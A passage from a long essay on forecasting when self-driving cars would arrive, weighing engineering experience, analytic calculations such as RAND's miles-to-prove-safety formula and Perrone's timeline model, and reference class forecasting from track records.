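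Missy Cummings, an engineer who had designed and tested unmanned systems for 20 years, saw many such cases after she became senior safety adviser at NHTSA in late 2021. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she drew five lessons for AI in general. One is for regulators to understand that "AI failure modes will not follow a predictable path". Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. According to Cummings, nobody had anticipated it, and experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Those cars had only driver assistance, but she reports the same fault in self-driving cars from many manufacturers.

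Another of her cases closely resembles that of the yellow boards. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's laser sensor had detected the bus correctly, but the software predicted where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected the laser data that conflicted with this prediction. Everyone at Cruise could have known that some buses bend in the middle, but this fact became dangerous only when combined with a particular way of predicting where a bus ends.

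Cummings extends the lesson to chatbots because they too make statistical guesses from past data. That is a reason to look for similar failures in chatbots, but her evidence comes from vehicles.

People's reactions to the machine are a second source of surprises. A driver who has followed human drivers for 30 years expects the car in front to brake for a reason. Cummings reported that self-driving cars seemed to be in rear-end collisions about twice as often as cars with human drivers. People have also put traffic cones on Waymo's cars. A company would not discover these reactions on a closed track, and it can't fully learn about them even on public roads until its cars are common enough for people to form habits around them.

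Other obstacles stay hidden until engineers have solved the main one. In February 2023 a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up traffic because a back door wasn't completely closed. A driver could fix this in a few seconds, but once the software can do the driving and the company removes the driver, an open door can leave the car blocking a street. Engineers could foresee some of these problems, as GM did when it designed the doors of its Cruise car. But a company has little reason to work hard on doors while its cars still can't handle left turns.

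### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, has given the best-known account of how all this delays a technology. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about a ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto "in 2014 or something like that". The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until about six years later.

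A perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable. Suppose the ride covered 20 miles. A car that fails once every 10 miles on average would finish without a failure about 12% of the time, so the ride is decent evidence that the car was better than that. But a car that fails once every 100 miles would manage it 82% of the time, and one that fails once every 1,000 miles would manage it 98% of the time. A company could never run a taxi service with a car that fails every 1,000 miles, but a passenger on one ride couldn't distinguish it from a car that fails once in 100 million miles.

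Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product the "march of nines." A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% of the time two, and 99.9% of the time three, and he thinks each nine takes about the same amount of work. The gap between demonstration and product is therefore widest where failures do serious harm, because those products need the most nines. He told Patel that this is also true of production software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

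If each tenfold cut in failures takes the same time, the forecast is a short formula:

years needed = years per tenfold cut × log₁₀(failure rate now ÷ failure rate required)

Suppose a car fails once every 10 miles and its failure rate falls tenfold every two years. A forecaster thinks the public will accept one serious failure per 100,000 miles, which is about seven or eight years of driving for an average American. Reaching that rate takes four tenfold reductions, or eight years. But the cars actually need to reach one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate of fatal crashes on American roads, which takes seven reductions, or 14 years. Her forecast is six years too early, even though she knew exactly how good the car was and how fast it was improving.

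She would get no warning along the way. After eight years the engineers would have removed 99.99% of the failures and still have six years to go. She also couldn't easily have looked up the standard the car had to meet, because it depends on what regulators and the public will tolerate. Cruise, for example, lost its permits after one terrible accident and a misleading account of its safety.

Two years per nine only loosely fits Karpathy's experience. He told Patel that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, or 1.7 to 2.5 years each. That range alone means seven nines could take anywhere from about 12 to 17.5 years. He was speaking from memory and gave no measurements, so the claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb.

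The rule should hold if every rare situation is equally rare, as in the imaginary city above, where each tenfold cut in danger takes another 23 million miles. But if some situations are far rarer than others, as seems likely, the fleet meets the more common ones first and then has to drive much further to find the rest. If the rates are spread evenly across many powers of ten, each new nine takes about ten times as many miles as the last. The company can then keep a steady pace only by expanding its fleet tenfold for every nine or by learning more from each mile. A forecaster can't tell from first principles how the rates are distributed in a real city.

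### Whether anyone could have foreseen Waymo's failures

Waymo's recent troubles allow a rough test, since they happened to the company with the most driverless experience in the country.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at the dark signals, the requests piled up, and cars waited in the street for answers. Power cuts are a known risk, and simple arithmetic shows how one could overload the staff. If an answer takes 30 seconds, Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants can give about 8,400 an hour. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California received remote help at stops an average of only about 73 times an hour. But if 1,000 cars each ask for help every five minutes during a power cut, the staff face 12,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows until the signals work again.

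There had also been a warning from the use of a rival's cars, rather than from theory. In 2023 Cummings described how 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. Someone who relied only on analysis in 2015 could have done the same sum, but only after guessing that the cars would ask people for confirmation at dark signals. As with the yellow boards, the power cut mattered because of a design choice that engineers made along the way.

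School buses were easier to foresee. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, so anyone who turned the traffic laws into a list of tasks would have included this. That list wouldn't have covered a remote assistant giving the car wrong information, as happened to Waymo, but an engineer who asked what happens when each part of the system fails, including the people, should have thought of it.

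In 2023, Cummings listed construction zones among the changing conditions for which companies must constantly update their software. Waymo had trouble with them on freeways in 2026. This case is a problem for both views. Analysis had identified the hazard, but not how long a solution would take. Experience wasn't enough either, since Waymo was driving millions of miles a week and still put cars on freeways before they could reliably handle construction zones.

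In each case somebody could have named the danger in advance. This weakens the claim that nobody can foresee a new technology's difficulties before it is used. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that nobody can tell beforehand which of the many foreseeable dangers will stop the service, or how many years engineers will need to fix them, which are the things a timeline forecast has to predict.

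Hindsight distorts this test in both directions. People who missed a problem have a reason to call it unforeseeable, and a chief executive would rather tell shareholders that reality was complex than that the company's analysis was poor. But once someone knows that the boards were yellow, the question about colour seems obvious. A fairer test would need lists of the obstacles people expected, written before the cars went into service, with estimates of how long each would take to overcome, but such lists are rare.

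### What to tell someone who has to plan

The most practical objection to the experience view is that it doesn't supply a date. A city planning a car park in 2016, to last 40 years, needed some idea of when people might stop driving themselves. The city wasn't building the cars, so it couldn't use the advice to "build it and find out", and a forecaster who offered only that advice would be refusing to give a probability.

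In practice, even people with an engineer's outlook turn to other methods when they have to name a date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, from August 2019, the New York University computer scientist argued that AI needs the same safety features as any other engineering project, in which "one designs for failure". But when asked about timing, Davis said he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within 50 years, and he supported this by analysis, listing unsolved problems such as common sense and the meaning of language. Karpathy reached his estimate of a decade for useful AI agents by averaging his impressions of the field and of how past predictions had turned out.

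Klein suggests getting experience early and cheaply and then revising the forecast, which is better than waiting. A developer could test a preliminary model of a jet engine for $5 million to $15 million, though serious problems might still turn up after it had spent $150 million. The early test predicted the engine's final performance much better than a design study could. By the time a company had spent a third to a half of the total, it could usually tell which engines would be good. A planner can similarly commit in stages, for example by building a smaller car park and keeping the land next to it.

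Klein also had some evidence that dates improve as work proceeds. He compared 35 estimates from eight missile programmes with what happened, and measured each error as a share of the time that really remained:

error = (actual time to go − estimated time to go) ÷ actual time to go

An estimate of five years when ten remain scores 0.5, and so does an estimate of one year when two remain. Scoring by ratio matters because an error in years will usually shrink as the end approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing. The estimates improved fairly continuously in seven of the eight programmes, and very quickly in five. In the eighth they got worse after development began and didn't recover until late. Klein called this a crude pilot study. The method also requires a finish date for each programme, so it can't include any that never finished, and a similar study of robotaxis would have to leave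 out Ford and GM.

Klein conceded that his strategy fails when most of the learning comes at the end, because the planner must then decide from first estimates, even if they are poor. He thought such cases were rare, though self-driving may be one, at least in part. Companies had many cheap early tests, from the desert races to the ride around Palo Alto, and these made forecasters more confident even though their forecasts were still wrong. A jet engine can run at full power for days on a test stand, but a car driving around Palo Alto on a fine afternoon encounters almost none of the rare situations in the long tail.

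## The view that analysis can predict difficulty

People who trust analysis claim that some facts about a future machine follow from what people already know, and that a planner can use those facts long before anyone builds the machine. For example, anyone can calculate by hand how little one pleasant drive around Palo Alto reveals about a car's safety, and how many miles would be enough. People who hold this view don't have to claim that analysis would have caught the yellow circuit boards.

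### What known physics can settle

The engineer Eric Drexler applied this idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), which describe tiny machines that would build products by putting molecules together in exact positions. Nobody could make such machines then or can now. Drexler's method, which he calls exploratory engineering, is to design a system that today's tools can't produce and use established physics to check whether it would work.

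An engineer who has to manufacture a pump must settle every dimension and keep the cost down. An exploratory engineer only has to show that at least one design would work, so he can pick one that is easy to analyse, even if it is clumsy, and give it wide safety margins. If a material might be only half as strong as he calculates, he can make the part four times as thick. His result is a minimum for what the technology can do, because later engineers will presumably find better designs.

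Spaceflight is the classic precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed a rocket gains as it burns its fuel:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket must be able to gain about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. The exhaust from a good hydrogen-oxygen engine leaves at about 4.4 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, the rocket must therefore start with about 8.5 times its final mass, so 88% of its launch mass is propellant. Engineers can meet this severe requirement, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up. Someone could have used this calculation decades in advance to work out that orbit was possible and that rockets would be mostly propellant, but not to predict that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

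Drexler likewise argues that his machines are possible, but his method doesn't produce a date, because the date depends on the route from today's tools to the finished machine, which an exploratory engineer deliberately leaves out. Even the claim of possibility is disputed. In an exchange published in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use such fingers. Wide margins protect a design only against the uncertainties its designer has thought of, and nobody has yet settled the argument by building one of the machines.

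People drive with two eyes and a brain, so nobody needed Drexler's method to show that a machine could drive. Physics does supply some necessary conditions. A car at 65 miles an hour that brakes firmly needs about 70 metres to stop, plus about 15 metres if it takes half a second to react, so its sensors must recognise an obstacle at least 85 metres away. But exploratory engineering depends on wide margins, which are hard to achieve in driving. Doubling the thickness of a beam only adds weight, but doubling a car's caution makes it brake for shadows, which can cause the driver behind to run into it.

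### How many miles would prove a car safe

The most successful analysis of self-driving cars addressed the narrower problem of how to prove them safe. In April 2016, four months before Ford promised a driverless car for 2021, the RAND Corporation published a short report by Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*. It calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

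Write F for the chance of a failure, here a death, in any one mile. The reliability R is 1 − F, the chance of getting through a mile without one. The chance of driving n miles in a row without a failure is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as the average human driver. If n is so large that Rⁿ is only 5%, such a car would rarely get that far without a death. An observer who sees a car do it can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than the human one. With C for the confidence,

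C = 1 − Rⁿ  
n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator is about −0.0000000109, which gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years. At this confidence level, showing that an event happens no more than once in a given distance requires driving about three times that distance without seeing it.

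This is the easiest test Kalra and Paddock considered, because it assumes the fleet has no failures. They also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The table gives the miles needed for each test, at 95% confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
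|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. At that pace it would have needed more than a thousand years to reach 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and that doubt about the cars' safety would probably remain when the public began to use them. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot services, and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in.

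A few days later, Bishop (2016), an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested an easier test in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. He pointed out that driverless cars would keep their seat belts and airbags, so crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Reading from RAND's graph, he estimated that this test would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. The test works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. They may not be, since software can make mistakes that people don't. In 2023, for example, a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, which few human drivers would do.

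This analysis can now be checked against ten years of driving. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. At more than four million miles a week, it passed RAND's 275 million within days. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total above 300 million in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). By then Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers for six years. Evidence on this scale came from the service itself, as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

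Driving that far isn't enough to pass the test, however. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, but the company doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it hasn't driven far enough for that. If one of those crashes killed somebody, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles under the version of RAND's formula that allows for failures, and a second death would raise it to about 578 million. Strictly, the formula also applies only to a car that stays the same, and Waymo has changed its software and vehicles many times.

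Evidence on injuries arrived much sooner, as RAND's table suggested it would. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported on a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published a study of 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. Clubic reports that the study found 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes, although in Austin the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers. Waymo's latest figure is 82% fewer injury crashes. Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in RAND's example.

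Some doubts remain about the comparison. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards because the police never hear of about a third of injury crashes. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said the present system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, and the safety engineer Phil Koopman complained that company dashboards can hide unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams. But these disputes are about how much safer the cars are on city streets, and few of the people involved now argue that the cars injure more people than human drivers do.

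RAND's estimate that statistical proof about deaths would take 275 million miles of driving has held up much better than its estimate that those miles would take 12.5 years. The 12.5 years assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which Kalra and Paddock chose because it was larger than any that existed. Waymo's present fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Anyone who read the 12.5 years as a forecast of when driverless taxis would arrive would have expected none before late 2028. That forecast would have been wrong by eight years, because it also assumed that regulators would demand the proof before they let anyone open a service. California requires 50,000 miles at each test stage. Kalra and Paddock had recognized that nobody could have the proof in advance, and the companies and regulators went ahead without it.

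Analysts who did give dates sometimes did reasonably well. In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey reviewed sensors, computing power, maps and software in *Self-driving car technology*, and estimated that fully autonomous cars were five to ten years away, with software as the main bottleneck. That meant 2022 to 2027, while car makers were promising 2020 or 2021. Robotaxis fit the range fairly well. Waymo was two years early, but Cruise and Baidu started charging for driverless rides in 2022, and the large expansion came in 2025 and 2026. The range looks too optimistic for a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere, though it has a year left to run. McKinsey could also study cars that had been tested for eight years, so its success was only partly due to analysis from principles.

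### The left turn

The best-known analysis that proved too pessimistic is *The New Division of Labor* (2004), in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out which jobs computers would take over. They reasoned that a computer follows rules, so it can do a task if somebody can write the rules down. A clerk who approves routine mortgages mostly applies a formula, but a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in a stream of sights, sounds and sensations. Levy and Murnane thought it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behavior".

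In October 2010, six years later, Google revealed that its cars had driven about 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Waymo's safety figures now include the manoeuvre. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections that involved injuries, compared with the roughly 404 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down what a driver does, but wrong to conclude that a computer therefore couldn't drive. They treated writing down a driver's rules as the only way to make a computer drive. Google's engineers did it without discovering those rules, by using lasers to measure the position and speed of oncoming cars, which a person has to judge by eye, and by combining detailed maps with software that learned from examples.

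Their practical advice held up better than their argument. They were writing about jobs, and someone who became a truck driver in 2004 because a computer couldn't do the work would still have had a job twenty years later, with little difference made by the date of Google's working prototype.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, drew the opposite conclusion from the same cars. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they quoted the passage about the left turn and contrasted it with Google's announcement. They argued that if computers could drive in traffic, machines were no longer limited to routine tasks. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on descriptions of those jobs, using nine measures of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each required, and applied it to 702 occupations.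 They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They put the probability at 89% for taxi drivers and 79% for drivers of heavy trucks.

Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what computers could technically do, not predicting how many jobs would disappear. They left the timing open, suggesting perhaps a decade or two. Nobody can score their percentages, because they are probabilities without a deadline. A decade has passed and people still drive nearly all taxis and trucks, but two decades won't have passed until 2033.

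Frey and Osborne's reasoning was weak where it counted driving as a solved problem because prototypes could do it under supervision. By 2013 Google had shown that a car could handle traffic for long stretches, but not that it could do so for 100 million miles or close a door left open. The car makers made the same mistake three years later, even with their own engineers to advise them. Frey and Osborne's error isn't simply evidence against analysis, because it came from reading too much into practical experience.

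### Why easy things are hard for machines

One theoretical argument gave forecasters reason to expect that self-driving cars would be hard to build. In *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, while engineers found it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

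Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and avoiding obstacles for hundreds of millions of years. Those that did it badly tended to die, so natural selection built large and efficient machinery in the brain for these tasks, which runs without our noticing. People have reasoned in abstract symbols for perhaps only a hundred thousand years, so we do it slowly and it feels like work. The effort a person feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a task needs.

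This reasoning suggests that driving is harder for machines than it looks. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about sixteen years learning to recognise objects, judge distances and guess what other people are about to do. An engineer has to build those abilities into a car first. A forecaster who had taken Moravec seriously would have given little weight to how easy driving feels and would have expected machines to master chess first, which they did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 23 years before Waymo opened its driverless service to everyone. Moravec's argument explains only part of that gap, since a chess program can also lose a game without hurting anyone and so doesn't need to be as reliable.

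Moravec used the argument to explain failures that he and other engineers had already encountered. He had spent the 1970s at Stanford working on a cart that steered by camera, and in 1979 it took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

Moravec's paradox ranks tasks by difficulty but gives no quantities. A forecaster can learn from it that driving is harder than it feels, but not whether automating it will take ten more years or fifty. To estimate dates, Moravec used the growth of computing power. He estimated that a machine would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match a human brain, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it several years early, but they still could not have driven a taxi.

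### An attempt to calculate the date

The most detailed recent attempt to get a date out of equations comes from Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*. Paul Perrone, who founded and runs the company Perrone Robotics, wrote that he had relied on gut feeling for two decades and wanted to know whether a quantitative model would do better. He counts the years from 2024 until each kind of vehicle is in wide use without limits:

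total = max(f × G, H) + (1 − f) × G + Q + P

H is the wait for fast enough computers, and G is the time needed to find and fix faults by testing. A fraction f of that testing can be done while the computers improve, and the rest has to wait until they are fast enough. Q is the time for a final test with no failures, and P is the time for production and approval. The calculation for robotaxis follows.

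*Computers.* Perrone supposes a robotaxi in a busy street has to plan around 55 other road users. In the worst case, each one doubles the number of operations, so the car needs 2⁵⁵ operations every tenth of a second. He assumes shortcuts reduce this to about 1%, which is still 340 times what a car's computer could do in 2024. If car computers double in speed every 2.5 years, H is 21 years.

*Testing.* Perrone takes a standard model from reliability engineering, in which the failure rate falls as a power of the distance driven:

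failure rate = α × s × miles^(−β)  
miles needed = (α × s ÷ target rate)^(1/β)

Here α sets how unreliable the car is at the start, β sets how quickly it improves, and s is the number of people who die in a fatal crash. He uses α = 0.0001, β = 0.4, s = 2 and a target of one death per 100 million miles, which the car would need 57 billion miles to reach. He then takes off 10% because taxis face slightly easier conditions than private cars, which leaves about 51 billion miles. He assumes a billion miles a year, real and simulated combined, so G is 51 years. With f at 70%, 36 of those years overlap with the wait for computers and 15 come after it.

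For Q, the final test, Perrone uses RAND's formula with a stricter target and a doubled distance. The formula he reaches is correct, but he makes a mistake in deriving it. He replaces ln(C) with −ln(1 − C) "for convenience", although at 95% confidence the second is nearly 60 times the size of the first. The formula gives 844 million miles, or about nine months of testing for robotaxis after the same 10% discount. P, production, adds five years.

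The sum is 57 years, so Perrone's date for robotaxis is 2081. The same method gives 2029 for mines and industrial sites, 2032 for delivery vans, 2067 for private cars and 2253 for trucks on highways. Perrone says robotaxis do only part of what a private car must do, but his date for them is later because he sets s at 2 for taxis and 1 for private cars.

Perrone doesn't publish a test of how much the dates depend on the inputs, but his equations are simple enough for anyone to run one. Each row below changes only what it lists.

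| Inputs | Date for robotaxis in wide use |
|---|---|
| Perrone's own values | 2081 |
| β of 0.5 | 2051 |
| β of 0.3 | About the year 197,000 |
| α of 0.001 | About the year 18,000 |
| One death per fatal crash | 2053 |
| 10 billion test miles a year | 2052 |
| β of 0.5 and 46 road users | 2030 |

Perrone calls β between 0.3 and 0.5 plausible, and α between 0.0001 and 0.001 plausible for a fairly mature vehicle. The dates vary so widely because 1/β is an exponent. With β at 0.4, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 316 times as many miles as the one before, which is much more pessimistic than Karpathy's view that each nine takes the same effort.

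Data from real driving don't yet determine β either. The reduction in serious-injury crashes went from 85% at 56 million miles to 95% at 271 million, which would put β at roughly 0.7. For all crashes with injuries, the reduction was 82% in both an earlier Waymo update and the latest one, which would put β near zero. The first estimate is based on a handful of crashes, and the second includes many crashes that other drivers caused, not all of which better software can prevent.

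Some of the dates already look doubtful. Perrone predicted that paid robotaxi service would arrive in 2051, as a stage before wide use, although Waymo was already charging for driverless rides when he wrote. He argued that Waymo's service didn't count because it depended on close oversight and narrow limits, whereas his milestone allows only "minimal or no" remote help. Remote staff still help Waymo's cars, and Perrone gives no figure for "minimal", so he and a critic could disagree about whether the service had reached the milestone.

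His safety thresholds are also hard to use. He asks for fewer than one failure in ten million hours, even from a pilot project. At 25 miles an hour, average American drivers cause a death more than twice that often. The equations use a much looser target, close to the human death rate per mile.

His date for wide use is safer for now, since it requires a service that can compete with human drivers on cost. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division includes other young businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's.

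Perrone forecast that self-driving highway trucks would not enter even paid service until 2138. A few months after he finished the paper, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. It soon put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request, but paid service looks very unlikely to take another century. Perrone conceded that his results for trucks might mean the model was too conservative.

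### Limits that depend on the method

Perrone's argument about computing requirements fails for the same reason as Levy and Murnane's argument about the left turn. Planning perfect paths for 55 road users at once does become mathematically unmanageable in the worst case. But a car doesn't have to find perfect paths, just as it doesn't have to follow a driver's unwritten rules. Waymo's cars handle crowded streets with the computers they have now, and people drive on those streets without solving the planning problem at all.

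Kalra and Paddock's result has lasted because it applies to any car, whether it uses cameras or lasers and whether its engineers wrote rules or trained a network. The rocket equation likewise holds for every rocket. A forecaster who hears that an obstacle will hold a technology back for decades can ask whether a machine that worked differently would still face it. If so, the obstacle is probably real, though people may accept it, as California's regulators accepted the lack of proof about deaths. Otherwise, the forecast depends on nobody finding a way to build that different machine.

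To predict a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast engineers will get past the obstacles. In Perrone's equations that speed depends mostly on β, which he recommends estimating from pilot projects and early services. She can use analysis to work out which number she needs and that a small error in it will make the predicted date badly wrong, but she has to get the number itself from people who have built the machine or from the history of other machines.

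## The view that forecasters should start from track records

A forecaster who can't calculate how fast engineers will overcome an obstacle, and who isn't building the machine herself, can still look up how similar projects and earlier forecasts turned out. Some people think she should do this before she learns anything about the machine. Theorists and engineers have both given badly wrong dates, so on this view neither a good argument nor years of engineering experience makes a predicted date much more trustworthy. They think she should keep her range of dates wide and adjust her estimate for the details of the case only as much as such details have proved reliable in the past.

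### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that people making forecasts rely mainly on the facts about the case in front of them, even when those facts are scanty, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. A publisher forecasting a new novel's sales, for example, might focus on its author, style and plot, and underweight how other novels have sold.

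They called one result of this the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many deadlines before. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often do it even when they are penalized for guessing too low. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems could each delay him, and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%, even though each is unlikely.

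Forecasters can instead ask how long such projects usually last, without trying to work out how this one might go wrong. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called this the outside view. They blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the more common inside view, in which people forecast from the details of the project at hand.

Their best-known example is about Kahneman, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes it at length. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long they still needed to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten.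 He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team ignored what he said and finished about eight years later.

The expert had known the record all along but hadn't used it until Kahneman asked. In an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the close match between the record and the result a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view, which he expected to be only roughly right.

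### Five steps from a guess to a forecast

Planners now call the method reference class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one at hand that their outcomes can serve as a starting estimate. Kahneman and Tversky's version has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in the class, and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an ordinary, intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
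4. Judge how well intuitive estimates of this kind predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect).
5. Pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but books of its type sell 4,000 on average. She thinks she could read two manuscripts and pick the better seller 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they convert her 80% into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

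The result depends heavily on ρ, which few planners know. If we take the curriculum team's guess as two years and the class average as eight and a half, a ρ of 0.2 gives a corrected estimate of 7.2 years, while a ρ of 0.6 gives 4.6 years, which would still have been much too short. The formula also leaves out the 40% of teams that never finished. Someone forecasting for Ford or GM in 2016 would have needed to estimate separately the probability that the company would give up.

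The same report advises keeping the range wide. When researchers asked people for a range that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2% or so. Weather forecasters did much better when predicting the next day's temperature, since they see the result of every forecast.

Knowing the details of a case narrows the range surprisingly little. Under standard statistical assumptions,

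range for this case = range for the class × √(1 − ρ²)

If forecasts correlate with outcomes at 0.4, a level many experts would be glad to reach, the range for one case is still 92% as wide as the range for the whole class.

For a new technology, the hardest step is often finding a class of similar past projects. Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the quantity being compared. A forecaster can compare how far a radar project and a robotaxi project overran their schedules, because overruns depend partly on how realistic planners are, and planners are similar everywhere. Comparing how many years each project took may not mean much, since the machines have little in common.

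The method has spread among people who plan large construction projects. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged its use on non-routine projects alongside traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Kahneman and Tversky themselves had written that nobody had evaluated the method systematically, and that some problems, such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia, have hardly any relevant past cases.

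### How old technology forecasts turned out

Forecasters can start from track records only if someone has scored earlier forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that named a year. They tested nine attributes that might affect accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking had a statistically significant effect. Forecasters who extended numerical trends predicted timing better than those who relied on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), which covers an earlier report from the same project.

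Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait, early or late. A forecast made in 2000 that an event would happen in 2010 would have succeeded if it happened between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% to 39% of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. The longer-range forecasts failed more often even though their window for success was wider.

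The robotaxi promises would have done badly on this test. Baidu came closest, but its driverless taxis took 33% longer than promised, just outside the window. Cruise took more than twice as long as promised, and Waymo took about four times as long. Ford's date would have passed the test if it were read as a forecast for the whole industry and the words about high volume were ignored, because the wait for Waymo's service was 22% shorter than Ford had promised.

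Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology as often as they underestimated it, though a reader who knows only the robotaxi story would expect them to underestimate it nearly every time. They also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied longer-range forecasts. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in the fields they knew, making 637 assessments. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as quite high, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure.

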